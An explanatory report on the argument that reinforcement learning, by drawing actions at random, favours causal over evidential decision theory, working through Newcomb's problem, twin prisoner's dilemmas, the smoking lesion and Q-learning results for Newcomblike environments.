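# Why reinforcement learning is said to favour causal decision theory: independently randomised actions and what follows from them

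## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts so that highly rated actions become more common. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view, from the philosophy of rational choice, that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The claim is that reinforcement learning in its usual form pushes a learner towards the choices CDT recommends. It rests on the fact that the learner draws each action at random, and nothing in its surroundings is correlated with that draw until the learner carries the action out.

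In most situations the claim makes no practical difference, because CDT and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), probably recommend the same action. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, grants this but adds that AI may expose the differences more often. The theories differ in cases involving predictors and copies, and software is easy to copy. Oesterheld also distinguishes the decision theory we would want an AI to follow from the one a given design implements. The claim about reinforcement learning concerns only the latter, so it could be true even if CDT is a bad theory of rational choice.

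### Policies and sampled actions

Suppose a program chooses each morning whether a delivery van takes the bridge or the tunnel. Each trip is an *episode*, a run with a beginning and an end. The *reward* is minus the number of minutes the trip takes, so a 20-minute trip has a reward of −20. The program's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as 73% bridge and 27% tunnel. The *sampled action* is the road the program draws from those probabilities on a given morning.

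Much of what follows depends on distinguishing the policy from the sampled action. The program samples "tunnel" on Monday and "bridge" on Tuesday from the same policy. Someone who had read its code on Sunday night would know the 73% probability but not which road the van would take.

Value-based learners, a common kind, estimate the reward they can expect after each action, called its *Q-value*, and derive their policy from those estimates. Suppose the Q-values are −20 for the bridge and −25 for the tunnel. An ε-greedy learner takes the bridge except on a small fraction ε of mornings. A softmax learner weights each road by the exponential of its Q-value divided by a "temperature". At temperature 5 this gives the 73/27 split above, and at temperature 1 it gives the bridge more than 99%. Policy-gradient learners adjust the probabilities directly, raising the probability of a sampled action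 in proportion to the reward that followed it.

*Exploration* is when the program sends the van down the road that currently looks worse. Without exploration, if the van once hit roadworks in the tunnel, the program might never learn that they had ended. Learning is *on-policy* when the program learns from trips made under its current policy, and *off-policy* when it learns about one policy from trips made under another, such as those in the logbook of the human driver who had the job before. The logbook may leave out some of the driver's reasons for his choices.

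### Evidential and causal expected utility

Both decision theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility, but they differ over which expectation to use. If A is the agent's act and U is the resulting utility, EDT picks the act a with the highest E[U | A=a], the expected utility given that the agent performs a. CDT picks the act with the highest E[U | do(A=a)], where do(A=a) means that an outside intervention sets the act to a, whatever would otherwise have produced it, and leaves everything the act does not cause unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise says that the probabilities of outcomes depend on the option one takes, and that for CDT this dependence must be causal and not merely evidential.

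Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement between EDT and CDT to the agent's beliefs about a hidden state of the world. When an EDT agent considers an act, it treats the act as evidence about the hidden state and updates its beliefs accordingly. A CDT agent keeps those beliefs fixed unless the act can change the state. Their example is a fictional parasite that makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. If someone hands you a kitten, stroking it would be pleasant, but people who stroke kittens are more likely to carry the parasite. EDT advises against stroking the kitten because doing so would be evidence that you have the parasite, while CDT advises stroking it because that does not infect anyone. Many people find CDT's advice more sensible in this example, though intuition often favours EDT in the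 next one.

These expectations are normally the agent's own. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticises the literature for rarely distinguishing an agent's subjective model from the objective facts, and separates them by adding a variable for the agent's model. The distinction is easy to miss in reinforcement learning, because many learners have no explicit model of the world and work from averages over past rewards.

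Under a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of disagreement is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. You know that a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). You also know that a reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left it empty if it expected you to two-box.

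Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. EDT treats one-boxing as strong evidence that the million is there, and two-boxing as evidence that the box is empty. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so EDT recommends one box. Under CDT, your choice can't affect the boxes, because they are already full or empty. Let p be your probability that the million is there, before you have considered either act. One-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends two boxes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the dilemma as a conflict between the principle of dominance (take the option that is better in every state of the world) and the principle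 of maximising expected utility.

With these sums, EDT switches to one-boxing as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of employers who guess whether a candidate is trustworthy and parents who guess what their children are up to, and they note that a predictor with access to an AI's source code could be much more accurate. Philosophers disagree about the correct answer. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

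When a learner randomises, the story must specify what the predictor predicts. In the usual version, it predicts the act. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) use a version in which it predicts the *policy*. If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.7, for example, the predictor knows this and fills the opaque box with the same probability, but it doesn't know in advance how the random draw will come out. They consider this version more realistic for AI, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly while anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities it uses.

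### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The other case needs no predictor. In a twin prisoner's dilemma an agent plays once against a copy of itself that has the same policy. Each chooses, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here come from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note about experiments on the language model Kimi K2.6:

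| Your action | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

In effect you decide whether to pay one point so that your copy gets two.

A CDT agent reasons that its choice has no influence on the copy's. Defecting scores one point more whatever the copy does (2 instead of 1 if the copy cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if it defects), so the CDT agent defects. An EDT agent reasons that the copy will probably choose the same action it does. If the match is perfect, cooperating scores 1 and defecting scores 0, so the EDT agent cooperates. If the match is weaker, EDT may recommend defecting. The strength of the match depends on what the agent already knows about its own policy. An agent that knew its exact probability of cooperating would learn nothing about the copy from the action it drew, so EDT would recommend defecting, as CDT does.

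The game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a point made in the Kimi note. The two points you get if the copy cooperates correspond to the opaque box, and the one point you save by defecting corresponds to the visible $1,000. The copy corresponds to the predictor, and the probability that it fills the opaque box is exactly the probability that you leave the visible money.

### The argument in five steps

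Laid out in order, the argument for the claim runs as follows.

1. The learner draws its action from its policy at random.
2. Given the policy and what the learner observes, the draw is uncorrelated with everything in the environment until the learner carries the action out.
3. So whatever the sampled action tells the learner about its reward is a causal effect of that action.
4. The learning rule strengthens actions according to that quantity.
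5. So learning favours the actions that CDT recommends.

Step 2 is the *independence premise*. The words "given the policy" matter because they allow the environment to depend on the policy to any degree. In the twin prisoner's dilemma it does, since the copy has the same policy. The premise rules out any further link between the environment and the draw.

In an example from the Kimi note, a policy cooperates 90% of the time. The learner's copy also cooperates 90% of the time, whichever action the learner itself draws. Over many episodes with that policy, the learner earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 when it cooperates and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 when it defects. This one-point gap is exactly the amount by which CDT rates cooperating below defecting (step 3). A rule that strengthens whichever action earned more will therefore strengthen defection (step 4). One participant in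 the discussion under the note describes the algorithms as improving the policy on the assumption that its other copies stay fixed.

The argument treats the sampled action as the thing chosen. Decision theorists usually speak of "acts", and in reinforcement learning either the policy or the sampled action could count as the act. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the agent's *decision* and the sampled action as the *act* that the decision selects. If the agent could instead set the whole policy before the predictor looked at it, the policy would be a cause of the prediction, and CDT applied to the policy would pick one-boxing. Throughout this report, "learning favours CDT" therefore refers to CDT applied to the sampled action, with the policy held fixed.

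### What "favours" can mean

People who say that reinforcement learning favours CDT do not all have the same thing in mind, and some apparent disagreements come from this.

The claim may be about the *quantity the learner estimates*, meaning that the number a learner attaches to an action approximates E[U | do(A=a)]. But a learner that averages the rewards that followed an action seems to estimate the evidential quantity E[U | A=a]. A commenter on *Language models can be utility maximising agents* says that a system looks like an EDT agent if it learns to predict utility from observed actions and then searches for the action with the highest prediction. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that an agent which repeats whatever high rewards have followed in similar past problems ends up with EDT. If steps 1 and 2 hold, the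 evidential and causal quantities are equal and the label is a matter of taste, even though Oesterheld's conclusion sounds like the opposite of the claim. If past choices were correlated with full and empty boxes for some other reason, the quantities differ and the label matters.

The claim may instead be about the *behaviour that learning settles on*, such as whether the learner one-boxes or two-boxes after enough episodes. Bell and colleagues prove results about this behaviour for learners whose environment may respond to their policy. This reading requires nothing of the learner's inner workings, so a program that stores two Q-values and has no concept of a cause can still two-box. In the discussion under the Kimi note, two participants used different readings. One held that PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, produces EDT, and the other replied that it produces CDT. They turned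 out to expect the same actions when the reward comes straight from the game's payoffs, and the second participant suspected that the remaining disagreement was largely terminological.

The most ambitious reading concerns the *theory that the trained system applies or endorses outside training*. This reading makes little sense for a program with two Q-values, but a language model can meet decision problems it never saw in training, and a user can ask it which decision theory is correct. The Kimi note addresses this reading and credits Mallen (2026) with an argument that reward-seeking models are likely to generalise towards CDT in their behaviour. Yet behaviour and professed belief could differ here as well. For example, a model might defect in every training game and still tell users that taking one box is sensible. One commenter on the note accepted that training gives an incentive to *act*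 as CDT recommends, but did not expect this to carry over into what a model says about CDT in the abstract.

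## Why an independently randomised action works like an intervention

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument depend on the difference between what an action indicates and what it causes. Philosophers often illustrate this difference with the *smoking lesion*, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless. Half the population carries a genetic lesion. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8, and everyone else with probability 0.2. The lesion also raises the risk of cancer from 0.1 to 0.5, whether or not the person smokes.

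The table follows 1,000 people, first when they decide for themselves whether to smoke and then when a fair coin decides for them.

| Group | Carriers | Non-carriers | Expected cancers | Cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers by choice | 400 | 100 | 210 | 0.42 |
| Non-smokers by choice | 100 | 400 | 90 | 0.18 |
| Smokers by coin | 250 | 250 | 150 | 0.30 |
| Non-smokers by coin | 250 | 250 | 150 | 0.30 |

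When people choose for themselves, smokers get cancer more than twice as often as non-smokers, even though smoking harms nobody. Sjölander describes the case as a standard example of confounding. The lesion is a *confounder*, an unobserved common cause of the act and the outcome. An EDT agent that knows only the population figures expects a cancer risk 24 percentage points higher if it smokes, so it abstains unless the pleasure outweighs that difference. A CDT agent that knows smoking is harmless will smoke if it enjoys it.

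### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*. In the smoking lesion, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer, with no arrow from smoking to cancer. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, and the probability of a whole situation is the product of these. With L for the lesion, S for smoking and C for cancer:

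P(L, S, C) = P(L) × P(S | L) × P(C | L)

The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents an outside intervention on such a graph. The operation do(S = smoke) deletes every arrow into S, sets S to "smoke", and leaves everything else unchanged. The factor P(S | L) disappears, and the lesion keeps its population-wide probability of 0.5. The cancer risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

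Conditioning on smoking gives a different risk, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, because 80% of the people who smoke by choice are carriers. The two sums differ only in the probability of the lesion. Letting a coin decide who smokes removes this difference because it stops the lesion from influencing smoking in the real population, just as the do-operator deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking in the causal graph.

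### The proof

A reinforcement learner's random draw plays the same role as the coin. Let π be the learner's policy, and let o be what it observes before acting, including any memory of earlier steps that the policy uses. Let e be everything else that affects the reward and that the action does not cause, such as roadworks in the tunnel, the contents of an opaque box, or the move a copy is about to make.

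Step 2 depends on how a program samples an action. The program generates a random number n between 0 and 1 and compares it with the probabilities in its policy. The delivery program of the earlier example takes the bridge if n is below 0.73 and the tunnel otherwise. The action is therefore a function of π, o and n. Once π and o are given, the action can carry no information about e that n does not carry. So if n is independent of e given π and o, the action is too:

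P(e | A=a, π, o) = P(e | π, o)

The derivation reduces the independence premise to the condition that the random number n shares no source with the environment and that nothing in the environment responds to n before the learner acts. Whether a particular system meets this condition depends on how it was built and can't be settled by mathematics.

For step 3, write r(e, a) for the expected reward when the learner does a in environment e, with π and o as given. Then:

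1. E[R | A=a, π, o] = Σₑ P(e | A=a, π, o) × r(e, a)
2. = Σₑ P(e | π, o) × r(e, a)
3. = E[R | do(A=a), π, o]

Line 1 averages the reward over the possible environments, weighting each by its probability given the action. Line 2 substitutes the independence premise. Line 3 follows from the definition of the do-operator, which deletes the arrows into the action. This does not change the probability of anything the action does not cause, so each environment keeps its weight from line 2.

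The left-hand side of line 1 is defined only if the policy gives action a positive probability. A learner that never takes the tunnel has no average for tunnel trips, which is why exploration matters. The weights P(e | π, o) may depend on the policy, as they do when the learner faces a copy of itself. But do(A=a) changes one sampled action and leaves π unchanged, so the equality compares actions under a single policy and does not give the effect of switching to another policy.

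### The comparison with a randomised experiment

Medical researchers randomise for the same reason. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take a certain substance get a certain disease less often. The substance may protect them, or people who care about their health may both take it and exercise more. If researchers decide at random who takes the substance, taking it is no longer evidence that someone exercises. Any remaining difference between the groups is then due to the substance or to chance.

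A reinforcement learner differs from a textbook trial in that it usually chooses actions with unequal probabilities, which depend on what it observes. Unequal probabilities do not distort a comparison if they are the same for every case in it. If they vary, pooling the cases brings confounding back. Suppose that half of all mornings are wet, that every trip takes 30 minutes on a wet morning and 20 on a dry one, and that the van takes the tunnel on 80% of wet mornings and 20% of dry ones. Over all mornings, the tunnel averages 28 minutes and the bridge 22, although the two roads are equally fast. A program that keeps separate averages for wet and dry mornings finds no difference. The proof therefore holds o fixed as well as π.

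### Learning from one's own experience

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, reach a similar result through causal graphs. Their Lemma 1 concerns any set of variables X that includes all the parents of A. For any other outcome Y,

P(Y | X=x, do(A=a)) = P(Y | X=x, A=a).

Someone who already knows every direct cause of an action learns nothing more about those causes from seeing the action, so deleting the causal graph's arrows into the action doesn't change what they should predict. This holds even without randomness. But a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, so the agent can't learn from experience how the alternatives compare, as it could if it randomised.

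Schulte and Poupart apply the lemma to reinforcement learning through a condition they call *observation-equivalence*, which holds when the policy that generated the data and the policy the learner is trying to improve respond to the same observations. A learner that acts in its environment and learns from the results meets this condition automatically. This is true even when it explores, because an ε-greedy learner's random actions and its usual choices depend on the same observations. Schulte and Poupart conclude that such a learner faces no unobserved confounder. They extend the equality from immediate rewards to the next state of the environment, and then to multi-step Q-values, since rewards and transitions determine those values.

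In their hockey example, a player is healthy with probability 1/2 and close to the goal with probability 1/2, and the goalkeeper is healthy with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when she is healthy and close, and a shot scores only if she is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. A player who knows that she is healthy and close has a 1/2 chance of scoring, whether she chooses to shoot or someone makes her. A coach who can see the player's position but not her health sees half of all shots from close range score. If the coach ordered a shot from close range without knowing the player's health, the chance of scoring would be only 1/4. The chances differ because the shots the coach sees come only from healthy players, whereas an ordered shot would not depend on the player's health.

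The equality also covers some questions about actions that weren't taken. A player who passed can use her averages to estimate what a shot would have been worth. But according to Schulte and Poupart, conditional probabilities are not enough for hindsight questions, which take the actual outcome into account. If a player who was healthy and close missed, she can infer that the goalkeeper was healthy, but her average over past shots includes both healthy and unhealthy goalkeepers.

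The argument that there is no confounder depends on the claim that "an agent is transparent to itself", so it knows the causes of its own actions. This is plausible for the observations a program feeds into its policy, but less clearly true of the random number, which the program may never record. An unrecorded number is not a confounder if it affects the reward only through the action. The proof therefore requires only that any causes of the action that the learner does not observe are unconnected with the rest of the environment, which is weaker than full transparency.

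Schulte and Poupart assume that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action, which excludes predictors that read the policy and copies that share it. By the proof above, the equality still holds for each policy separately when a predictor is present. But averages gathered under one policy may not apply under another, because the predictor may fill the boxes differently.

When a learner draws its own actions independently, the probability of a consequence given an action, P(c | a), equals its probability under an intervention, P(c | do(a)). Standard reinforcement learning algorithms use P(c | a), so *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) classes them as *associative* rather than causal. It repeats Pearl's warning that someone relying on associations alone might stop seeing the doctor to avoid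 a diagnosis. However, an agent that visited the doctor at random would find that visits don't make people ill. The warning does apply to a learner that studies other agents' records, since observed and interventional rewards can differ when there are unobserved confounders, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

### Why the equality does not single out CDT

For an agent that knows π and o, the first and last lines of the proof are the quantities that EDT and CDT maximise. These are equal for every action, so the two theories rank the actions in the same order. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor might read the policy of an agent that knows it one-boxes with probability 0.7. The opaque box then contains the million with probability 0.7, whichever action the random number produces. One-boxing has an expected value of $700,000 and two-boxing $701,000,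 so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

Someone could therefore cite the theorem to show that reinforcement learning favours EDT, provided they meant EDT for an agent that knows its own policy. The CDT label is preferable because CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent knows about its policy, while EDT may recommend taking only one if the agent is unsure of its policy.

The smoking lesion case works the same way. Suppose the lesion acts through the policy, so that carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. A person who knows that her probability is 0.8 can infer that she is a carrier, and her cancer risk is 0.5 whether or not she smokes today. For someone who knows that her probability is 0.2, the risk is 0.1 either way. The risks of 0.42 and 0.18 appear only when one pools the two groups.

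### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT made a very similar argument in the 1980s. The *tickle defence* starts from the idea that a lesion which makes people smoke must do so through something they can feel, such as an urge or "tickle". A smoker who has noticed the urge already has evidence of the lesion. Lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence, so EDT permits her to enjoy it. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, names Ellery Eells and Huw Price as prominent users of the strategy and applies it to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on your inclination and you have already noticed it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the boxes, so EDT recommends taking both.

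The main objection to this defence, which Stern reports as widely accepted, is that a predictor might also track whether you follow through on your inclination. If two people both feel inclined to take one box, the predictor may correctly foresee that only one of them will, so their choices still carry information about the boxes. For a reinforcement learner, the corresponding predictor would foresee the random draw as well as the policy, which the independence premise excludes. The defence also makes the substantial assumption that people know their own inclinations accurately. For a program, the designer can write down the policy exactly and keep the random number separate from the environment.

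### Conditioning on an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced. Both sides could agree to maximise conditional expected utility and disagree only about whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings it about. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock concludes from their paper that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions.

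The proposal relies on the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom of the theory of causal graphs. It implies that two variables are independent if neither causes the other and they have no common cause, as long as one has not conditioned on a common effect. An intervention has no causes in the graph, so it is independent of everything that is not downstream of the act, including the predictor's forecast. Conditioning on an intervention to take both boxes therefore leaves the probability of the million unchanged, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing. The random number in a reinforcement learner closely fits this description of an intervention, because it has no causes in the environment and, given the policy, it determines the action.

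It is less clear that human choices work like interventions. A person facing Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor has been right about other people, and she has no reason to think she is an exception. Stern offers a possible reply, that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. Schwarz objects that interventions may not be available. Suppose that earlier causes completely determine what an agent does, and that the predictor sometimes errs only because it has imperfect information about those causes. A robot might be in this position and would still have to decide what to do.

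Schwarz also considers an agent whose muscles sometimes move because of random electromagnetic fluctuations. The fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, but they are not something the agent does, and they do not depend on its beliefs or desires. The same objection applies to a reinforcement learner's random number if one regards the draw as a choice. As part of an experiment, though, the draw is useful because it is independent of everything else, just as a drug trial needs a lottery that does not favour patients who are likely to recover.

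The most damaging objection is that an agent may be uncertain about the chances. In an example that Schwarz bases on Stern's work, an agent is equally confident in two hypotheses. A certain intervention and a good outcome each have a chance of 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, and the two events are independent on either hypothesis. Yet if the agent learns that the intervention has occurred, it should become 90% confident in the first hypothesis, and its probability for the good outcome should rise from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The intervention is then evidence for something it does not cause, so conditioning on interventions is not guaranteed to give the same advice as CDT.

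Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, repairs the proposal by requiring *chance transparency*, which means that someone making a genuine choice must be certain of the chances that she will choose each option. This requirement plays the same role as the words "given the policy" in the independence premise. Schwarz prefers an older version of CDT due to the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. It evaluates each act under each hypothesis about how outcomes depend on acts, then averages the results, weighted by the agent's present confidence in each hypothesis. The second line of the proof has the same form, with the environments e as the hypotheses, and it contains no intervention.

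Chance transparency does not help when the agent already knows about an effect of its choice. Stern describes a pregnant woman who has learned from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. The cause may be a genetic condition or smoking, and the outlook is better if it is smoking. Deciding to smoke would be evidence against the genetic condition, although it can't change the baby's genes. The proof avoids this problem by requiring o to come before the action, but poorly timed records can violate that requirement. Schulte and Poupart mention driving data in which a car's brake light appears at the same time step as the braking that switched it on. Stern deals with such cases through a stronger requirement, *chance indifference*, that every option be equally likely. A van program with a 73/27 policy fails this requirement, though the proof still applies to it.

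### Agency as the source of causal knowledge

Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, points out that probabilistic theories of causation and of rational choice both have trouble with spurious correlations, and both handle it by dividing the possibilities into suitable groups and calculating within each. This leaves open whether to explain rational choice in terms of causation or causation in terms of rational choice, though the name "causal decision theory" suggests the first.

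Price (1991), in *Agency and probabilistic causality*, holds that, roughly, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for an agent to bring about the second. On this account, smoking does not cause cancer in the lesion story because abstaining is not an effective way to avoid cancer. Price also defends EDT, arguing that if an agent assesses its acts as its own free acts, the spurious correlations should disappear from its evidential probabilities, so EDT needs no separate causal ingredient.

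A learner with two Q-values can estimate causal effects by varying its own actions and averaging what follows, provided that nothing in the environment shares a source with the random number. The proof relied on this condition, which is a fact about the world outside the learner. If it were false, the learner would compute its averages in exactly the same way, but they would no longer measure causal effects.

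The usual objection to defining causation through agency is that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, which makes the definition circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses this charge against manipulation theories of causation in general. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* adds that Price's account has difficulty with claims about single cases, such as whether one particular cigarette caused one particular illness. A learner's averages do not settle such claims either, much as a hockey player's scoring average doesn't show whether a different shot would have gone in.

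## What Q-learning converges to when the environment responds to the policy

When a learner changes its policy, a predictor or a copy may respond, so averages gathered under the earlier policy can go out of date. Bell and colleagues studied this process in learners that estimate a Q-value for each action. Their main result is that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action the policy takes must be the best one available while the policy stays fixed, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes.

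### Cars that other drivers learn to cut off

The motivating example is a self-driving car that has to arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose the makers compare two driving styles by letting the car pick "careful" or "aggressive" at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car has picked, so they treat it the same every day. The car has fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys on careful days, and the makers decide that careful driving is worth the extra time.

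They then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars in this way. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for one day, given the car's reputation. It couldn't measure the effect of the reputation itself, because that was the same on careful and aggressive days.

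Recommendation systems have a similar problem. A viewer may skip a cat video she would enjoy because she expects that the site would then show her only cats, so the success of one recommendation depends on the site's whole policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the further example of markets and institutions that form expectations about an agent and act on them.

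Weis, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard theory of model-free reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds no model of its environment, treats policies as separate from that environment. The theory usually uses a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a) that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards. A *Newcomblike decision process* is the same except that the transition and reward functions also take the policy π as an input, becoming T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π).

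The environment may respond to the policy in any way, whereas game theory would assume that the other drivers respond in whatever way serves them best. Most of the results require the response to be *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the policy's probabilities makes only a small change in transitions and rewards. Bell and colleagues think this is realistic because even someone who has an agent's source code may be unable to work out its exact probabilities. That person would have to run the code many times and count how often the agent takes each action, and a slightly different policy would produce only slightly different counts.

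### Newcomb's problem as a bandit

A decision process with a single state is called a *bandit*, after the slot machine. To turn Newcomb's problem into one, Bell and colleagues put 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque box. As before, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability, p, with which the agent one-boxes. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. An agent that follows the policy earns

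p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing beats one-boxing by 5 in every row, yet the policies get worse further down the table. In the car example, two-boxing corresponds to careful driving, which is the better choice on any particular day, but being known for it leads to worse results.

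The top row also violates the Bellman optimality equation, on which most value-based methods rely. Under this equation, the value of a state under the best policy equals the value of the best action available there. Here the best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10, but the best action under that policy is to two-box, which would earn 15.

### One run of Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values. After the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

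Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. With a single state and no discounted future value, the rule simplifies to Q(a) ← (1 − α) × Q(a) + α × r, so each Q-value is a running average of the rewards that followed that action. The entry for the other action does not change.

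The learner also chooses actions by a rule, which can be either the ε-greedy or the softmax rule described earlier. Exploration usually fades as ε or the softmax temperature falls towards zero.

A softmax learner with temperature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 might estimate the value of one-boxing at 9 and two-boxing at 6.8. It then one-boxes with probability p = 0.9, so the opaque box is full nine times in ten. One-boxing earns 9 on average, so that estimate stays roughly the same. When the random number selects two-boxing, the box is still probably full, because the predictor knew only p and could not foresee the draw. If it is full, the learner gets 15, its estimate for two-boxing rises to 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 15 = 7.62, and p drops to 0.80.

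Two more draws like that would raise the estimate for two-boxing to 8.36 and then 9.02. Even if the estimate for one-boxing stayed at 9, p would fall to 0.66 and then 0.49. The estimate for one-boxing would also start to fall, because the predictor now fills the box less often and one-boxing more often earns nothing. Both estimates decline from here. With the temperature kept at 1, they settle about 5 apart, which leaves p below 1%, and p goes to zero if the temperature does. The learner's earnings fall from 9.5 per episode at the start to about 5.

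The learner only compares its one-boxing draws with its two-boxing draws, so it never compares a policy of 0.9 with a policy of 0.1.

### Ratifiable policies

Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected reward, including discounted later rewards, of taking action a in state s when the agent's policy is π and the environment responds to π. Bell and colleagues call a policy π *strongly ratifiable* if, in each state, every action it takes with positive probability maximises q_π. In the Newcomb bandit, the only such policy is always to two-box, because under any policy the expected reward for one-boxing is 5 lower than for two-boxing.

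Their Theorem 2 has two conditions. The learner must be *greedy in the limit*, meaning that the probability that it takes an action whose Q-value is appreciably below the highest goes to zero. Its Q-values must also be *accurate in the limit*, meaning that if the policy converges to some π, the Q-values converge to q_π. If a learner meets both conditions and its policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often.

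To prove this, suppose the limit policy is π and some action is worse than the best one by δ when the agent follows π. Since the Q-values converge to q_π, this action's Q-value will eventually stay at least δ/2 below the best action's. The greedy condition then drives the action's probability to zero, so π gives it probability zero.

Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two common variants, SARSA and Expected SARSA, satisfy the accuracy condition in any continuous process, provided that the learner stores its Q-values in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and reduces its learning rates suitably. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the learner can correct any early mistake, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that noise dies away. Once the policy has nearly stopped changing, so has the environment's response to it, and the learner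 faces something very close to an ordinary Markov decision process. The usual convergence proof then works with a small extra error that vanishes. Theorem 2 also covers a neural network in place of a table, under the substantial assumption that the network's estimates converge to the right values.

Theorem 3 shows that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. If we fix the environment's response to a policy π, we get an ordinary Markov decision process, which has one or more optimal policies. π is strongly ratifiable if it is one of them. The set of all policies is closed, bounded and convex. The set of optimal policies for each π is non-empty and convex, and it depends on π in a suitably continuous way. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some π is in its own set of optimal policies. Theorem 3 does not establish whether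 a learner can find such a policy.

Theorem 5 does not require the learner to explore forever. The Q-values need to be accurate only for actions the learner keeps taking, so the conclusion is weaker. The actions in the limit policy must be equally good, but they may be worse than actions outside it. Bell and colleagues call such policies *weakly ratifiable*. The proof is the same as before, except that there is no guarantee about actions the learner has stopped taking. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing. A learner that starts with estimates of 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing and never explores will one-box forever, receiving 10 each time and never discovering that two-boxing would have yielded 15. The drift towards two-boxing in the run above depended on exploratory draws as much as on the update rule.

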